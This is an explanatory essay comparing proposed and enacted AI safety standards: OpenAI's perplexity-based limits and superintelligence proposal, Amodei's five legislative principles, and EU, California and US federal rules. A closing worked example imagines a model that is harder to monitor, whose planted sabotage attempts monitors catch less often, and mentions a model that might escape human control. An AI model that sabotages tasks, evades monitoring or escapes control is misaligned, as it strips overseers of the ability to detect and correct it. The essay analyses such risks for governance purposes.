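OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. The last column shows the typical (geometric mean) probability each model assigned to the right token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

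| Model or level | Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| A later model | 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematical problems | 47% |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | Unknown | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they can understand and monitor AI better, for instance by finding a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that he expects powerful new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. That uncertainty is a good reason for such a limit, because perplexity might show a model's general improvement before anyone knows what it can do, whereas tests can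 only look for abilities somebody has thought of.

Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki admits. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any particular task. It also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, which may be the most serious problem. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. A developer could stay within the limit and still make its models far more capable through later training.

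Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some of the text is unpredictable. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, a model that improved from 0.76 to 0.68 would have closed half the gap. If it were 0.30, the same improvement would have closed only about a sixth.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a lower (better) log-perplexity doesn't always mean more correct answers. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gets nine right but is 99.9% confident in every answer, so its single mistake raises its log-perplexity to 0.69. The other gets only eight right but is 80% confident in every answer, so it has a better log-perplexity of 0.50 despite being less accurate.

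These problems make perplexity a poor standard by itself, but it could be a useful warning sign alongside other tests, as Pachocki proposes. He has not set the first limit or a date for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Microsoft's head of AI objects that companies' scores are not directly comparable. No other developer had publicly agreed to the plan when The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) appeared.

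### A limit on superintelligence

Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the test should focus on how well people can monitor the system.

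OpenAI says its product could become too capable even if it worked as intended, which is an unusual thing for a company to say. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. But the proposal contains no number and names nobody who would enforce it. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published three years earlier, was more specific. It suggested a limit on how much AI capability could grow each year and an international authority that could inspect and restrict the most powerful projects.

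Altman calls the new proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. One detail is how to measure the gap between a person and a machine that is better at mathematics but worse at something else. Another is who judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. If each company judged its own safeguards, the proposal would add little to OpenAI's existing framework.

### Amodei's five principles

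On the same day, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes them in detail:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
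4. Developers would have to wait before they used a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
5. The government could block training or use if capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Companies that followed these rules would still be liable for harm, and states could make stricter rules of their own.

According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, the waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and an authority could extend it considerably. Amodei compares it to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Even if AI could design and train its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The 14-day wait Anthropic is trying out would allow 26.

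But the rule limits only how often a new generation appears, so each one could still be much more capable than the last. A developer might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough to trigger it. And a wait is not itself evidence that a model is safe, so it is useful only if evaluators examine the model during that time and the authority extends the wait when they find a problem.

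The fifth principle matters most for the argument about prudence because it would make progress conditional on safety. It also goes well beyond a draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge. The government would thus have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas the fifth principle could hold a model back because its safeguards had not kept up.

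Critics don't think this is enough. Casar answered Amodei by repeating his call for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The thresholds, which Amodei leaves for lawmakers to set, will determine how strict his plan is.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the broadest law in force. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to test them, assess and reduce severe risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and to order a model off the European market.

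A code of practice explains how developers can comply. Developers who sign it must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if their model meets that level. They propose the level themselves, although the Commission can object. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the same pattern, with a procedure for accepting risks and separate tiers for loss of control.

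California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law doesn't say how safe a model must be. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on disclosure.

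METR (2025) has published a template for companies writing a framework, based mainly on the European code and partly on California's law. METR warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore meet much of what the law requires and still run a risk that METR would consider unacceptable.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to develop a system under which companies give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that such a review is reasonable in principle but objects that the government has published no criteria for it. The government can put pressure on companies, as it did when it used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. But until it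 publishes criteria, developers can't know what standard they have to meet, and the public can't judge whether that standard is strict enough.

Three bills would replace this with published rules. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Under it, government evaluators would test models inside the companies before anyone used them, even internally, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

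Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Anthropic kept improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, it would make about 34 months' worth of progress by then. The president could also veto any of these bills. To override a veto, supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, as Wiblin explains. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives in January, so even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more representatives.

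### One model under each standard

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is more capable than its predecessor and passes every safety test, but is harder to monitor. In trials with sabotage attempts planted by researchers, monitors caught 95 of the old model's 100 attempts but only 80 of the new model's 100. The developer wants to let its own researchers start using the new model, then release it a month later.

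| Standard | What must the developer show? | To whom? | By when? | If it can't? | May this model proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | It took sensible precautions | A court | After harm | It pays damages | Yes |
| As low as reasonably practicable | More precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth | A regulator or court | Before use and throughout | It adds precautions or stops | Not yet |
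| Numerical ceiling | Risk is below a set figure | A regulator | Before use | It stops | Not on this evidence |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists agree it is safe, and the public supports it | Scientists and the public | Before development | The ban continues | Yes, unless it counts as superintelligence |
| Sanders–Casar bills | It meets federal safety rules | A federal agency | Before development continues | Up to 20 years in prison | No, if above 10²⁵ operations |
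| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Its own leaders | Before release, or earlier if Critical | It holds the model back | Its leaders decide |
| Anthropic's policy 3.0 | What the risks and safeguards are | Mainly itself and the public | In regular reports | No automatic pause | Probably |
| OpenAI's November proposals | Monitoring is good enough | Not stated | Before each threshold | It doesn't cross | Only below the threshold |
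| Amodei's principles | It passes tests, and safeguards have kept up | Government or licensed testers | Before training or use | Government may block it | Not past a threshold |
| EU law | It has assessed and reduced severe risks | European Commission | Before and after release | Fines or withdrawal | Probably, if it can defend its assessment |
| California law | It has published and followed its framework | The state and the public | Before and after release | Fines | Yes |
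| SAFE AI Act | It meets government standards | Commerce Department | Before internal use | Government may block it | Depends on standards not yet written |

The developer can go ahead most easily if someone else has to show that the model is dangerous, or if the developer only has to disclose what it is doing. The model passed the tests, so a regulator who had to prove danger would have little evidence. If the model later caused harm, a court might well find the developer careless for ignoring the weaker monitoring, but the ruling would come too late to prevent the harm.

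With weaker monitoring, a new model can fail a standard that the old one meets, even if both have the same test results. Suppose the standard allows uncaught serious sabotage in at most 1 task in 100,000, and tests support a claim that each model attempts serious sabotage in no more than 1 task in 10,000. If monitors miss 5% of the old model's attempts, at most 1 task in 200,000 involves uncaught sabotage, so the old model passes. If they miss 20% of the new model's attempts, the figure is 1 in 50,000, so the new model fails.

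The new model would be as safe as the old one if it were better aligned and attempted sabotage in only 1 in 40,000 tasks. To show this, the developer would need evidence that didn't depend on the monitors. But a model that is harder to monitor is probably also harder to test, because testers also rely on a model's written reasoning to work out what it is trying to do.

The duty to reduce risk as far as practicable leads to a similar result. One obvious precaution is to keep the model isolated while the developer's researchers try to restore the old level of monitoring. If the model might be able to escape human control, a few months' delay is unlikely to be grossly disproportionate to the risk. If it could do no more than leak some files, the developer might reasonably go ahead without waiting.

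The best standard would combine parts of several proposals. A government would set the acceptable risk, because the risk falls on everyone, and experts would turn it into thresholds for capability and monitorability that testers can measure. Independent testers would check the results before the company used a model internally. A model that failed would stay in isolation until the developer had improved the monitoring or shown that another safeguard made up for the lost monitorability. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, more than a dozen in all, asked for part of this. They want the government, not the companies, to set binding standards, with mandatory independent audits.

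The drawback is that a rule meant to slow developers down could stop them for years. Pachocki himself expects monitoring to get harder as models improve, and doubts that safety research will keep up with the fastest progress in pretraining. If he is right, many future models would fail for the same reason as this one. A developer that accepts the rule has to accept the possibility of a long halt, and other developers have to be under the same rule, or the most careful one will fall behind.
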